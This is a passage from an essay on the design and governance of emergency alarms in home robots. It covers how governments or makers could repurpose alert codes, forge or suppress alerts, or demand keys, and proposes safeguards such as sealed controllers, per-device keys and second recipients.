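An alarm's uses could expand in a similar way. A message that reserves one byte for the type of emergency has 256 possible codes and might need only five. A government could ask makers to assign a spare code to drug use or an unregistered guest. A sealed controller that rejects every unassigned code would make this difficult in robots already sold. A legal limit, like the ban on tracking in eCall's rules, is also useful, but a later parliament can repeal it without changing the hardware.

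Neither limit stops someone from changing what triggers an existing code. If an AI on the main computer decides what counts as a suspected assault, an over-the-air update could make it report shouting as one, and the module would still accept the message. A button is much harder to repurpose this way because somebody has to press it.

### When the authorities are the danger

Greece later had a wiretap scandal that required no intruder. In 2021, with a prosecutor's approval, its intelligence service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who became leader of an opposition party that December. When the tap became public in 2022, the head of the service resigned, and the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, called it legal but politically unacceptable. Better cyber security would not have protected Androulakis, because the system was working as its designers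 intended.

Robot makers also sell the same hardware in countries with very different laws. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecoms and internet companies to give the security authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. A silent listening mode designed for Swedish dispatchers could be far more dangerous in a robot sold to a Chinese dissident.

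A government could also misuse an alarm that only sends short messages. In the United States, a forged alert could give the police an excuse to enter a home without a warrant. Digital signatures would not prevent this if the government could demand the private keys from the maker, so each module should generate its own key when the owner first switches it on.

The authorities can also ignore a real alert. If a man who attacks his partner is a police officer, her call for help may go to his colleagues. Each alert could therefore go to a second recipient at the same time, such as a women's refuge in another town. The refuge could not force entry, but it would have its own record of when she called and could ask the police what they had done.
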